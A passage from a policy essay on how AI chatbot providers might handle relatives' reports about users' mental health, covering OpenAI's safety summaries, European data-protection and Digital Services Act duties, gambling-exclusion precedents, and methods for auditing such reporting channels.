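To make the model more careful for two weeks, a provider needs a way to carry a warning from one conversation to the next. OpenAI has built one, called *safety summaries*. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short factual notes about things a user said earlier that may matter in a rare, dangerous situation.

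Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT on Monday that she wants to die, and on Wednesday opens a new chat to ask about the effects of a painkiller. The Wednesday question looks ordinary by itself. A separate model, trained to reason about safety, can write a note about Monday's conversation that helps ChatGPT answer more carefully on Wednesday. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time, uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and distinguishes them from ChatGPT's ordinary memory.

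OpenAI tested the system on deliberately difficult cases in which the danger became clear only over time:

- Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.
- Within a single long conversation, related changes to training improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.
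- In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.
- In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with the summaries and answers written without them.

The improvements are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting points. If the model had responded safely in 40 of 100 hard cases, a relative improvement of 39% would bring that to about 56, leaving 44 failures. An average accuracy of 4.34 could mean that most notes contain a trivial slip, or that a few are badly wrong, which would be much worse for the people concerned.

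The system covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It covers mania or psychosis only when one of those dangers is also present, so it would not write a note about the woman planning her company.

### Adding a relative's report to a summary

No provider is known to put reports from relatives into a system like this. OpenAI's announcement describes notes about earlier conversations and mentions no outside source.

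After checking the account, a reviewer could add a note without much difficulty, such as: "On 4 June another person reported that the user had slept three hours in two nights. Message times are consistent with this. Do not encourage overnight work. Expires 18 June." This would give the model the missing fact and an instruction narrow enough to follow.

The claim in the note has to stay attributed to another person. The next time software condenses the note, it could easily shorten "another person reported that she is not sleeping" to "user is not sleeping".

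A note could also create apparent evidence for itself if the summarising model recorded the user's complaints about the extra care as suspiciousness. To prevent this, the software should ignore those complaints when deciding whether to renew a note, and a note based on a report should expire unless a reviewer finds new evidence.

Reviewers should keep unsupported reports out of the summaries. The argument that some extra care does little harm applies to a single reply, and is weaker when a note affects every chat a person has for two weeks.

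### The people who read the conversations

All of this depends on reviewers, and providers have published very little about them. OpenAI has a one-hour target for Trusted Contact alerts, but its account of its safety work doesn't include staff numbers or actual review times. In the Pulitzer Center investigation of the company's small review team, a woman called Sarah recalls feeling that she read people's diaries for a living.

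OpenAI employs many other people to read chats. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed in September that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. Their job is to improve the model, partly by making it less flattering, and they don't see usernames, so they can't help in a crisis. But hiring them suggests that OpenAI can afford human readers.

By a rough calculation, a reporting channel might need about 80 reviewers. This assumes that each report takes half an hour, that each reviewer reads for 30 hours a week, and that, on the figures assumed earlier, a software check passes about 4,700 of a week's 45,600 sincere reports to a person. If people checked every report without the software, the provider would need about 760 reviewers. Both estimates leave out malicious reports, appeals and night cover. Reviewers who read this material all day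 would also need breaks from it.

Speed is just as uncertain. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company publishes median times for handling complaints about content in Europe, recording times of 30 minutes or less as zero. OpenAI could publish the same figure for crises. For now, outsiders have to rely on tests, and the results are discouraging. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a test in which campaigners posed as children in crisis. OpenAI failed to notify the parents in almost all cases. The test can't show whether the software missed the danger, the reviewers were too slow, or the reviewers judged the danger less serious.

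A provider that can't review reports quickly should say so on the form. Otherwise, a mother may wait for an answer she expects within the hour, when she would have called someone else had she known it could take three days.

### How gambling companies exclude a player

Gambling companies have had to deal with relatives' reports about adult customers for years, and some countries have written the procedure into law.

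Germany's State Treaty on Gambling, in force since July 2021, allows a company to ban a player who has not asked for a ban. It works like this:

1. A relative or anyone else tells a gambling company about the player. The company's own staff can also raise the concern.
2. The company considers whether it knows, or has to assume from the facts, that the player is at risk of addiction, is over-indebted, can't meet financial obligations, or stakes sums out of proportion to their income or wealth.
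3. The player gets a chance to respond before the ban takes effect.
4. If the company goes ahead, it enters the ban in OASIS, a national database that casinos, slot-machine halls and most online operators must check before they let someone play.
5. The ban lasts at least a year and doesn't end by itself. The player has to apply in writing to lift it, and has to wait a further month after applying.

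OASIS records bans on a few hundred thousand people, most of whom asked to be banned. Relatives' reports therefore account for only a small share of the bans, possibly because relatives don't know about the procedure or because companies are slow to turn away their best customers.

In Singapore, a committee of assessors with no money at stake decides whether to exclude a gambler. A close relative applies to the National Council on Problem Gambling for a *family exclusion order*, which keeps the gambler out of the casinos and can also cover other gambling. The committee hears from the family and the gambler, but it can make a provisional order first if the matter is urgent.

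Both systems let the accused person answer, and Singapore's provisional order protects the family in the meantime. An AI provider could copy this by letting one reviewer impose a mild limit for a few days, then requiring a different reviewer to consider the user's answer before extending it.

Gambling is an easier case in other ways. The company can see the stakes, bank statements can prove the debts, and someone wrongly banned loses only a pastime. A chatbot user may lose a tutor, a translator and a tool for work. A year's ban based only on a relative's report would be far too harsh, and only a national database could make it effective. That database would list people whom chatbot companies consider mentally ill, which would be much more dangerous than the problem it was meant to solve.

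### Whether the provider must tell the user

A provider that limits an account should normally tell the user what has changed, when the limit will end and how to object. Without that information he can't correct a mistake, and he may blame himself or the model for behaviour that someone else's message caused. The provider should also tell him that an outside report played a part, but not who sent it.

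Telling the user about a report that led to nothing is harder to justify. He would learn that somebody thinks he is ill, wonder who it was, and perhaps accuse the wrong person. On the figures assumed earlier, about 40,000 well users a week would receive such a notice. But if the provider never sent these notices, a woman whose ex-husband reports her every month would not find out and could not tell her lawyer.

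A reasonable compromise would be for the provider to delete an unsupported report quickly and tell the user if reports about her keep coming. But providers in Europe aren't free to choose their own compromise, because data protection law already regulates what they must tell her.

### Health data in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a report that a man has stopped taking his antipsychotic is *health data*, which organisations may not use unless a specific exception applies. Britain kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU. The EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about Meta that the ban on using sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct, so it also covers false reports.

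The clearest exception is explicit consent, which a user can give in an advance instruction. Another covers *vital interests*, meaning roughly someone's life, but it applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and a reviewer can't judge whether that is so. A third requires a national or EU law that allows the use for reasons of substantial public interest. Britain has such a law for safeguarding children and adults at risk, which can apply when asking for consent would defeat the purpose. A German statute expressly requires gambling companies to act on reports, but no law that specific exists for AI providers.

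A provider might therefore argue that European law forbids it to accept reports. OpenAI would find this hard to argue, because it already looks for signs of suicidal intent in European users' chats and needs a legal exception to do that too. But a health report from outside does add new sensitive data. The safest solution would be a short law that permits providers to check urgent reports and requires them to delete the rest.

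**Notice.** When an organisation gets information about a person from someone else, Article 14 of the GDPR generally requires it to tell that person within a month, including where the information came from, as ISW Legal's *Information to be provided (data not obtained from the person)* explains. The rule exists because people need this information before they can use their other rights, according to an opinion in case C-169/23 at the Court of Justice of the EU.

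One exception, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, applies if notifying the person would seriously impair the purpose of using the data. The organisation must then protect the person's rights in some other way. A provider could probably rely on this exception to delay notifying a man who believes his family is poisoning him, at least until a doctor has seen him, but it could hardly do so for every report. Another exception covers professional secrecy, which binds a psychiatrist but probably not a content reviewer.

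**Access.** A user's right to a copy of his data covers the report and any note the reviewer wrote, and the provider normally has a month to answer. The right also covers any available information about the source, but the copy must not harm the rights of other people. In 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice weighed a tenant's interest in knowing who had complained about smells from his flat against the informant's interest in secrecy.

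A provider can therefore promise to withhold a reporter's name only where the law allows. It should ask at the start whether the user might hurt the reporter if he learned who made the report. Fear of violence would weigh heavily in favour of withholding the name. A man who lied that his wife was psychotic would have a much weaker claim to secrecy, since she may need his name to take him to court.

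People can have inaccurate data corrected, but a report such as "His sister says he hasn't slept since Tuesday" may be an accurate record of an inaccurate claim. The user can demand that the provider add his own statement, so that anyone who later reads his sister's version also reads his. If he disputes the facts, he can ask the provider to stop using the report while it checks them. He can also ask it to erase data that it no longer needs or never had a right to use, and he can complain to a data protection authority without paying for a lawyer.

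**Automated decisions.** The GDPR restricts decisions made by software alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects, and the rules are stricter when those decisions are based on health data. Switching the AI to a gentler tone would probably not count as significant, but suspending an account that someone uses for work might. A person should therefore make any decision to suspend an account, and must be free to reject the software's recommendation.

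### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has rules on people who misuse reporting, also gives users rights when a company restricts them. It is unsettled how many of those rights apply to a private conversation with a chatbot.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a *very large online search engine* under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must meet extra duties by January 2027, including assessing and reducing risks to users' mental well-being. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under the Act's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*.

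The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Many people use ChatGPT without ever searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say it is an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately, although OpenAI may have to assess the chat function's risks as a system related to search.

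The rights that matter to a restricted user depend on other categories in the Act:

- **Reasons.** A *hosting service*, which stores information for its users, must explain certain restrictions. A chatbot that saves conversations plausibly qualifies, whichever company runs it.
- **Appeals.** An *online platform* must also offer a free internal complaint process for at least six months, with a person involved in the decision, and users can take the dispute to an independent body. But a platform has to disseminate information to the public, under the definition in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, and a private chat with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini doesn't do that. Grok's public replies on the social network X are a different matter.

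OpenAI's European transparency report covers the ordinary ChatGPT interface as well as search. In it, OpenAI says that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the Act's complaint process, but it does not promise an appeal to every user it limits.

The duty to give reasons may not cover restrictions based on health reports. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* excerpts Article 17, which applies the duty to restrictions imposed because the user's content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. If OpenAI shut a man out at night because his wife had reported that he was manic, it would not be claiming that his content did either. He might have no right to reasons under the Act, while a man suspended for threatening someone would. A provider could avoid giving explanations by calling every restriction a wellness measure.

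Where the duty applies, the explanation must give the facts behind the decision, say whether software was involved and tell the user how to challenge it. It should identify whoever sent a notice about illegal content only where strictly necessary. According to the Finnish regulator Traficom, the user must have the explanation by the day the restriction starts, if the provider has his contact details. Providers should voluntarily apply the same standard to limits imposed for health reasons, and delay the explanation only if giving it would put someone in danger.

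The Act also requires a company to tell anyone who reports illegal content what it decided, according to *Obligations for providers of hosting services*, from Bulgaria's communications regulator (CRC). This conflicts with the case for keeping the outcome from the person who reported. A mother's message that her son isn't sleeping alleges no illegal content, so the rule wouldn't apply to her. But a controlling husband could describe his wife's messages as illegal threats and claim the right to be told the decision. Reviewers should answer only the allegation about content and leave out anything they learned about the wife's health.

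OpenAI's general appeals policy is looser than these rules. Under it, the company "may notify" a user of its reasons and "may reassess" its decision, with no deadline. European users can contact the company by telephone or through an AI chat on its help site. A man who has lost his account because his wife thinks a chatbot made him ill may therefore have to explain his case to an AI first. His appeal should reach a person before the limit runs out.

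## How to audit a reporting channel

A user can appeal a mistake only if he knows that something has changed. If a provider quietly makes its model more careful with him, he may never find out that someone reported him. The provider may also tell the reporter nothing, with good reason, since any answer could reveal what he types. Only the provider has the records, so neither the user nor the reporter can tell a careful refusal from neglect. When Doe sued, months after OpenAI's only reply, she still didn't know whether anyone had opened her former boyfriend's account.

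An outside auditor could check whether a reporting channel works without revealing the user's secrets to the person who made the report, or that person's secrets to the user. The auditor would need a complete log of reports and a way to check it against what happened outside the company.

### What the log should contain

Suppose a mother writes on 4 June that her son has been awake for two nights. The log entry might look like this:

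| Field | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Arrived 4 June, 21:10; a person first read it 5 June, 08:40 | Whether reports wait overnight |
| Claimed relationship | Mother; last saw him in April | Whether staff trust some relatives too readily |
| Verification | Confirmed her email address; no identity check | Whether staff relied on an unproven identity |
| Corroboration | He sent messages throughout both nights; reviewer did not read them | Whether the evidence fits the claim, and how far staff intruded |
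| Decision | Model will not encourage overnight work until 18 June | Whether similar reports get similar responses |
| Reason | Message times match the claim | Whether the reviewer weighed this report or used a stock phrase |
| Notice | Told the user 5 June; sent the mother a receipt only | Whether he had a chance to object |
| Appeal | He replied 6 June that he had started a night job; another reviewer lifted the limit 7 June | How fast the provider corrects mistakes |
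| Outcome | Mistaken report; no sign of danger by 7 July | Whether the decision held up |

The mother was wrong, the reviewer's mild response was reasonable, and the provider reversed it within two days. An auditor could learn all this without reading any conversations.

The log has to include reports that staff rejected or never read, and reports that arrive by an unexpected route. Doe wrote to two ordinary email addresses, so a log of web forms alone would have missed her emails. Staff should be able to add to an entry but not rewrite it, because after a death someone may be tempted to make the recorded reason for dismissing a report look better.

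This conflicts with the user's interest in having an unsupported report deleted quickly. The provider could keep the dates, the decision and the reason code for every such report, and delete the names and the allegation from all but a small random sample. It would keep that sample in full for a few months, until the auditors had seen it.

### What to measure

**Time to first human review** should run until a person reads the report, since software can send a receipt in seconds. A median alone can mislead. If staff read 60 of 100 reports within an hour and leave the other 40 for three weeks, the median is still under an hour. The provider should also publish how long it took to read 95% of reports and how many remain unread.

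**Positive predictive value**, the share of reports that turn out to be right, is harder to establish. The provider should separately publish the share of reports that users' conversations supported, and leave auditors to estimate how many reports were right. It must not count its own restrictions as proof that a report was right, because that would repeat the mistake of treating every Missouri driver who lost a licence as unfit.

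**The share of restrictions reversed** could be low because the decisions were good or because few users knew they could appeal. If 1,000 restrictions lead to 50 appeals and 25 succeed, the provider has reversed only 2.5% of its restrictions but half of those appealed. It should publish all three counts.

**The share of reports judged malicious** depends on how hard staff look and what they count. It will be zero if they never investigate reporters' motives and high if they treat every unconfirmed report as a lie. An audit should count reports containing a claim the provider has disproved separately from those that merely look suspicious.

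**Differences between groups** can reveal errors that don't show up in an overall figure. Software developed mainly on English conversations might misclassify ordinary religious language in Arabic as delusional. A higher rate of wrongful restrictions among Arabic speakers would be much stronger evidence of this than a higher rate of restrictions overall, which could also arise because their relatives report them for different reasons. Providers often don't know a user's ethnicity and shouldn't start collecting it for an audit, but they can usually compare languages and countries.

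### Harm that follows a dismissed report

The harm from missed cases is the hardest thing to measure. When a user objects to a wrongful restriction, the provider has a reason to review it. But if the provider didn't act on a report from a user's mother, the user may be in hospital, dead or using another chatbot, and the provider sees only an inactive account in each case.

Such harm is also rare among dismissed reports. The figures assumed earlier imply that each week a provider with 800 million users would dismiss about 41,000 sincere reports after its software found nothing. About 1,700 of those would concern people who were ill. If one in a hundred of the 1,700 came to serious harm soon afterwards, that would be 17 people, and a random sample of 300 dismissed reports would have only about a 12% chance of including a report about any of them.

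Whenever the provider learns from a family, a court or the press that a user has died, been arrested or had a long hospital stay, auditors can also check whether anyone had reported that user earlier. This would give a minimum number of missed cases but not a rate, since families who never contact the company or a journalist would not be counted.

A complete count still would not show how much of the harm the provider could have prevented. Jim's illness might have followed the same course even if Grok had asked him about his sleep every night.

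### Blind re-review by outside specialists

The most direct check is to have other people decide the same cases again:

1. The auditors, not the provider, draw random samples from the full log, taking restrictions and dismissed reports separately.
2. Someone removes names and other identifying details, along with the original decision and everything that happened later.
3. A clinician and a domestic abuse specialist each read what the first reviewer could have read at the time. They decide independently what they would have done.
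4. The auditors compare these answers with each other, and then with the provider's decision.
5. Where both specialists disagree with the provider, it has to explain its decision or correct it.

Hiding the outcome from reviewers matters because almost any dismissal of a report looks careless to someone who knows the user later died. A reviewer who specializes in domestic abuse may notice that a woman reported as "paranoid" is describing a husband who really does read her messages.

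The specialists will also disagree with each other. In a study mentioned earlier, three psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating chatbot replies, and judging a stranger's sanity from an edited transcript is probably no easier. If the two specialists disagree in a third of cases, a provider that disagrees with either of them that often may be doing nothing wrong.

Re-review works better for checking restrictions than for finding missed cases. If an ill man talked only about football, an outside psychiatrist reading his conversations will see no more sign of illness than the provider's staff did.

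### What a sample of 300 can show

Suppose the specialists re-review 300 randomly chosen restrictions and find none wrongful, meaning that they would have imposed every one on the same evidence. The sample still wouldn't show that the provider makes no mistakes.

If the true share of wrongful restrictions is *p*, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a true rate of 0.5%, that chance is 22%, so finding none would not be surprising. At 1%, it falls to about 5%. If the auditors find none, they can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing three by the sample size gives approximately the same upper limit.

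On the earlier assumptions, software would pass about 4,700 sincere reports a week to human reviewers. If each led to a restriction, the provider would impose about 245,000 restrictions a year. Even if the audit found no errors, up to one per cent of these, or about 2,400, could be wrongful.

Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take a sample of 3,000 with no wrongful restrictions. If two specialists each spent half an hour on every case, the review would take 3,000 hours instead of 300. Small groups need their own samples. If only 15 of the 300 users wrote in Portuguese and none was wrongly restricted, the true rate for Portuguese speakers could still be as high as 18%.

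The calculation also assumes that the specialists recognise every wrongful restriction they see. If they miss half, the limit doubles to about 2%.

### Test reports on dummy accounts

Auditors can also send reports whose truth they already know, because they invented the user:

1. They open accounts and hold ordinary conversations on them for several months, so that the accounts don't look new. In some, the invented user gradually shows signs of mania. In others, he is well, or she is afraid of her partner.
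2. Clinicians write sincere reports about these users, including some honest mistakes. Domestic abuse specialists write malicious ones, mixing true details with lies as a controlling partner might.
3. The auditors send them by every available route, including the support address and the chat window. They send some in pairs that differ only in the user's name or the reporter's relationship.
4. They record each reply, each change to the account and anything the reply reveals, such as whether the user has an account at all.
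5. They compare what they saw with the provider's log.

The last step would let an auditor use the log to tell whether staff had read and rejected a complaint or never read it. Outside tests such as CCDH's can't show this.

Results from small tests need the same caution as samples. Even if the provider resists all 60 malicious reports in a test, up to about 5% of similar reports might still succeed. Real abusers also know their victims and may be better liars than the specialists.

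Dummy reports take reviewers' time away from real users, so the auditors should send only a few each day. One senior employee should know which accounts are fake and be ready to stop a referral before police arrive at an invented address. The reviewers shouldn't know, or they will handle the reports more carefully than usual.

### Following up users and reporters

Dummy accounts can't show whether a restriction helped anyone, so somebody has to ask real people:

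1. The reporting form asks whether an independent researcher may contact the reporter later, and how to do so safely.
2. One month and three months after the report, the researcher asks what happened to the user and whether the reporter sought help elsewhere.
3. Separately, the researcher invites a random selection of the provider's users to a survey about their health and their experience of the service. It includes both reported and unreported people, so an invitation doesn't reveal that someone made a report.
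4. The provider supplies a code showing which respondents had a report or a restriction. The researcher combines the code with their answers without learning their names.
5. The researcher publishes the response rate for each group alongside the results.

The survey could ask whether a user had been in hospital, moved to another chatbot or hidden symptoms from the model. Users who know about a restriction could say whether it helped. Women whose partners had threatened to report them could say so without making an accusation to the company.

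Auditors also need to check reporters' answers, because someone who lied in the original report will probably lie again in the follow-up. And the people the provider failed worst may be the least likely to reply. If 300 of 1,000 reporters respond and three describe a suicide attempt after a dismissed report, auditors can't assume the same rate among the 700 who didn't respond.

### What the law already makes providers publish

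California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) will require companies that run *companion chatbots* to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. The law defines these chatbots as systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, which may well include ChatGPT. Under section 22603, companies must state how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and for stopping the chatbot from encouraging them. The office will publish data from these reports.

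A count of referrals is a poor measure of safety. It will rise if more users are suicidal, but also if the software becomes more sensitive or shows the same person a helpline number ten times. The section doesn't cover mania or psychosis, and it doesn't provide for warnings from relatives. A company couldn't add them to its report, which may include "only the information listed", but it could publish more elsewhere. An earlier version would have required regular independent audits and a count of how often companies detected suicidal thoughts, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

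A newer California law, Adam's Law, comes much closer to a reporting channel for relatives, but it covers only children. The governor signed it in September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies that let children use their companion chatbots must have a public mechanism by July 2027 for third parties to report child safety risks. They must also have their compliance independently audited by 2029 and every two years after that, though smaller companies are exempt until 2032. CIO Dive reports that California has also created a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence.

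Adam's Law doesn't require a company to read reports by any deadline, reply to them, or count them. The company writes the public summary of its own audit, and any full report the Attorney General obtains stays confidential. A version described in the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026) would have let the public read brief summaries of other people's reports and given researchers access to audit data, but neither provision survived. An auditor could meet the law's requirements by confirming that the company has a form and a policy for it. Even a more thorough audit under the law would not help the mother of a 26-year-old.

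The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish *transparency reports* on how they moderate content. The templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) include several figures that a reporting channel would need. Companies must report the accuracy of their automated moderation, including its *precision* (another name for positive predictive value) and *recall* (the share of real cases it finds). Online platforms must also report how many decisions they reversed after complaints and how many people they suspended for sending manifestly unfounded notices.

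These reports would still miss most of what matters here. A relative's warning about someone's health doesn't count as a notice. Companies may also leave notices they decided not to act on out of their median response time. A company that acted on one notice within an hour and rejected 19 others after six months could publish a median of one hour. The templates include rows for the number of moderators at very large online platforms, but these rows don't apply to search engines, and ChatGPT is designated as a very large search engine.

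Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the designation brings independent audits and access to data for approved researchers from January 2027. A researcher could ask for records of how OpenAI handles warnings about users' mental health. OpenAI might answer that those records concern private chats rather than search.

### Regular public reports

In an October 2025 New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, Adler made a simpler proposal, calling on OpenAI to publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. Altman had just announced that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotic content for adults. Adler wanted evidence that the problems had been mitigated, and noted that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish regular reports on other kinds of safety data.

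OpenAI released its estimates of psychosis and suicidal planning that week, but Adler objected that it gave no earlier figures for comparison. A share of 0.07% could be half or twice what it was six months earlier. OpenAI's safety overview from that month lists public reports on enforcement and security threats among its transparency work, but none on warnings from relatives.

Adler was writing about risks to users in general, and a quarterly report could easily include a page on outside reports. The page would give the measures described above, defined the same way each time. If OpenAI changed a definition, it would recalculate the previous quarter so that readers could see whether the service or only the counting had changed. NHS England already publishes this kind of information about Martha's Rule, including how many calls led to a change in treatment.

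Publishing the figures would also put some pressure on providers that refuse reports, because having no figures is harder to defend when a competitor publishes its own. But a provider could look better by making its form hard to find, since fewer reports mean faster reviews and fewer visible mistakes. The test reports would help reveal this by measuring how long a determined stranger takes to reach a person.

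### Intimate conversations in the audit

Users may reasonably object to an auditor reading conversations that a reviewer has already read. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Some wrongly believed that HIPAA protected their chats as it would protect what they told a therapist. The sample was small and came from a single recruitment website, so it can't show how common the belief is. But anyone who holds it would probably be shocked to learn that an employee had read their messages, and more so if an outside psychiatrist had too.

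A detailed account of a marriage can identify both people in it even with the names removed, so the auditors should start with the log and the times of messages, and open conversations only when they can't settle the question without them. They should read the conversations on the provider's systems and take no copies. Adam's Law allows similar limits, including restrictions on note-taking, but a provider could use such limits to obstruct an audit. The auditors therefore need to be free to record their findings and to say publicly if the provider blocked their work.

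The provider could also let users opt out of the audit. That would respect people who don't want any more readers, but it would bias the sample if, for example, women with controlling partners opted out more often. The auditors should publish how many users opted out.

With those limits, a yearly audit might involve opening the conversations of 600 people, while the provider's staff would review 4,700 reports every week under the earlier assumptions. The audit adds a small intrusion and is one of the few ways to find out whether staff are reading far more than they need to.

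### Whether published rules help abusers

A provider that publishes its exact thresholds would show a controlling husband what to report. If he knows that two sleepless nights and one strange belief are enough to open a week of his wife's conversations, he will report both. Someone who wants to hide a plan could also learn which phrases to avoid.

This is a good reason to show the thresholds only to auditors, but not to hide the results or the basic rules. A frightened mother needs to know which facts to include, and a woman whose husband threatens to report her needs to know that his word alone can't close her account. The provider should also merge very small counts. If a quarterly report listed one malicious report from Luxembourg, the man who sent it might recognise it as his and realise that the provider had judged it malicious.

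Nobody knows how much publishing the rules would help a liar, but the auditors could measure it. They could give the rules to half of the people writing malicious test reports and withhold them from the other half. If the first group succeeded more often, the provider would know it was publishing too much.
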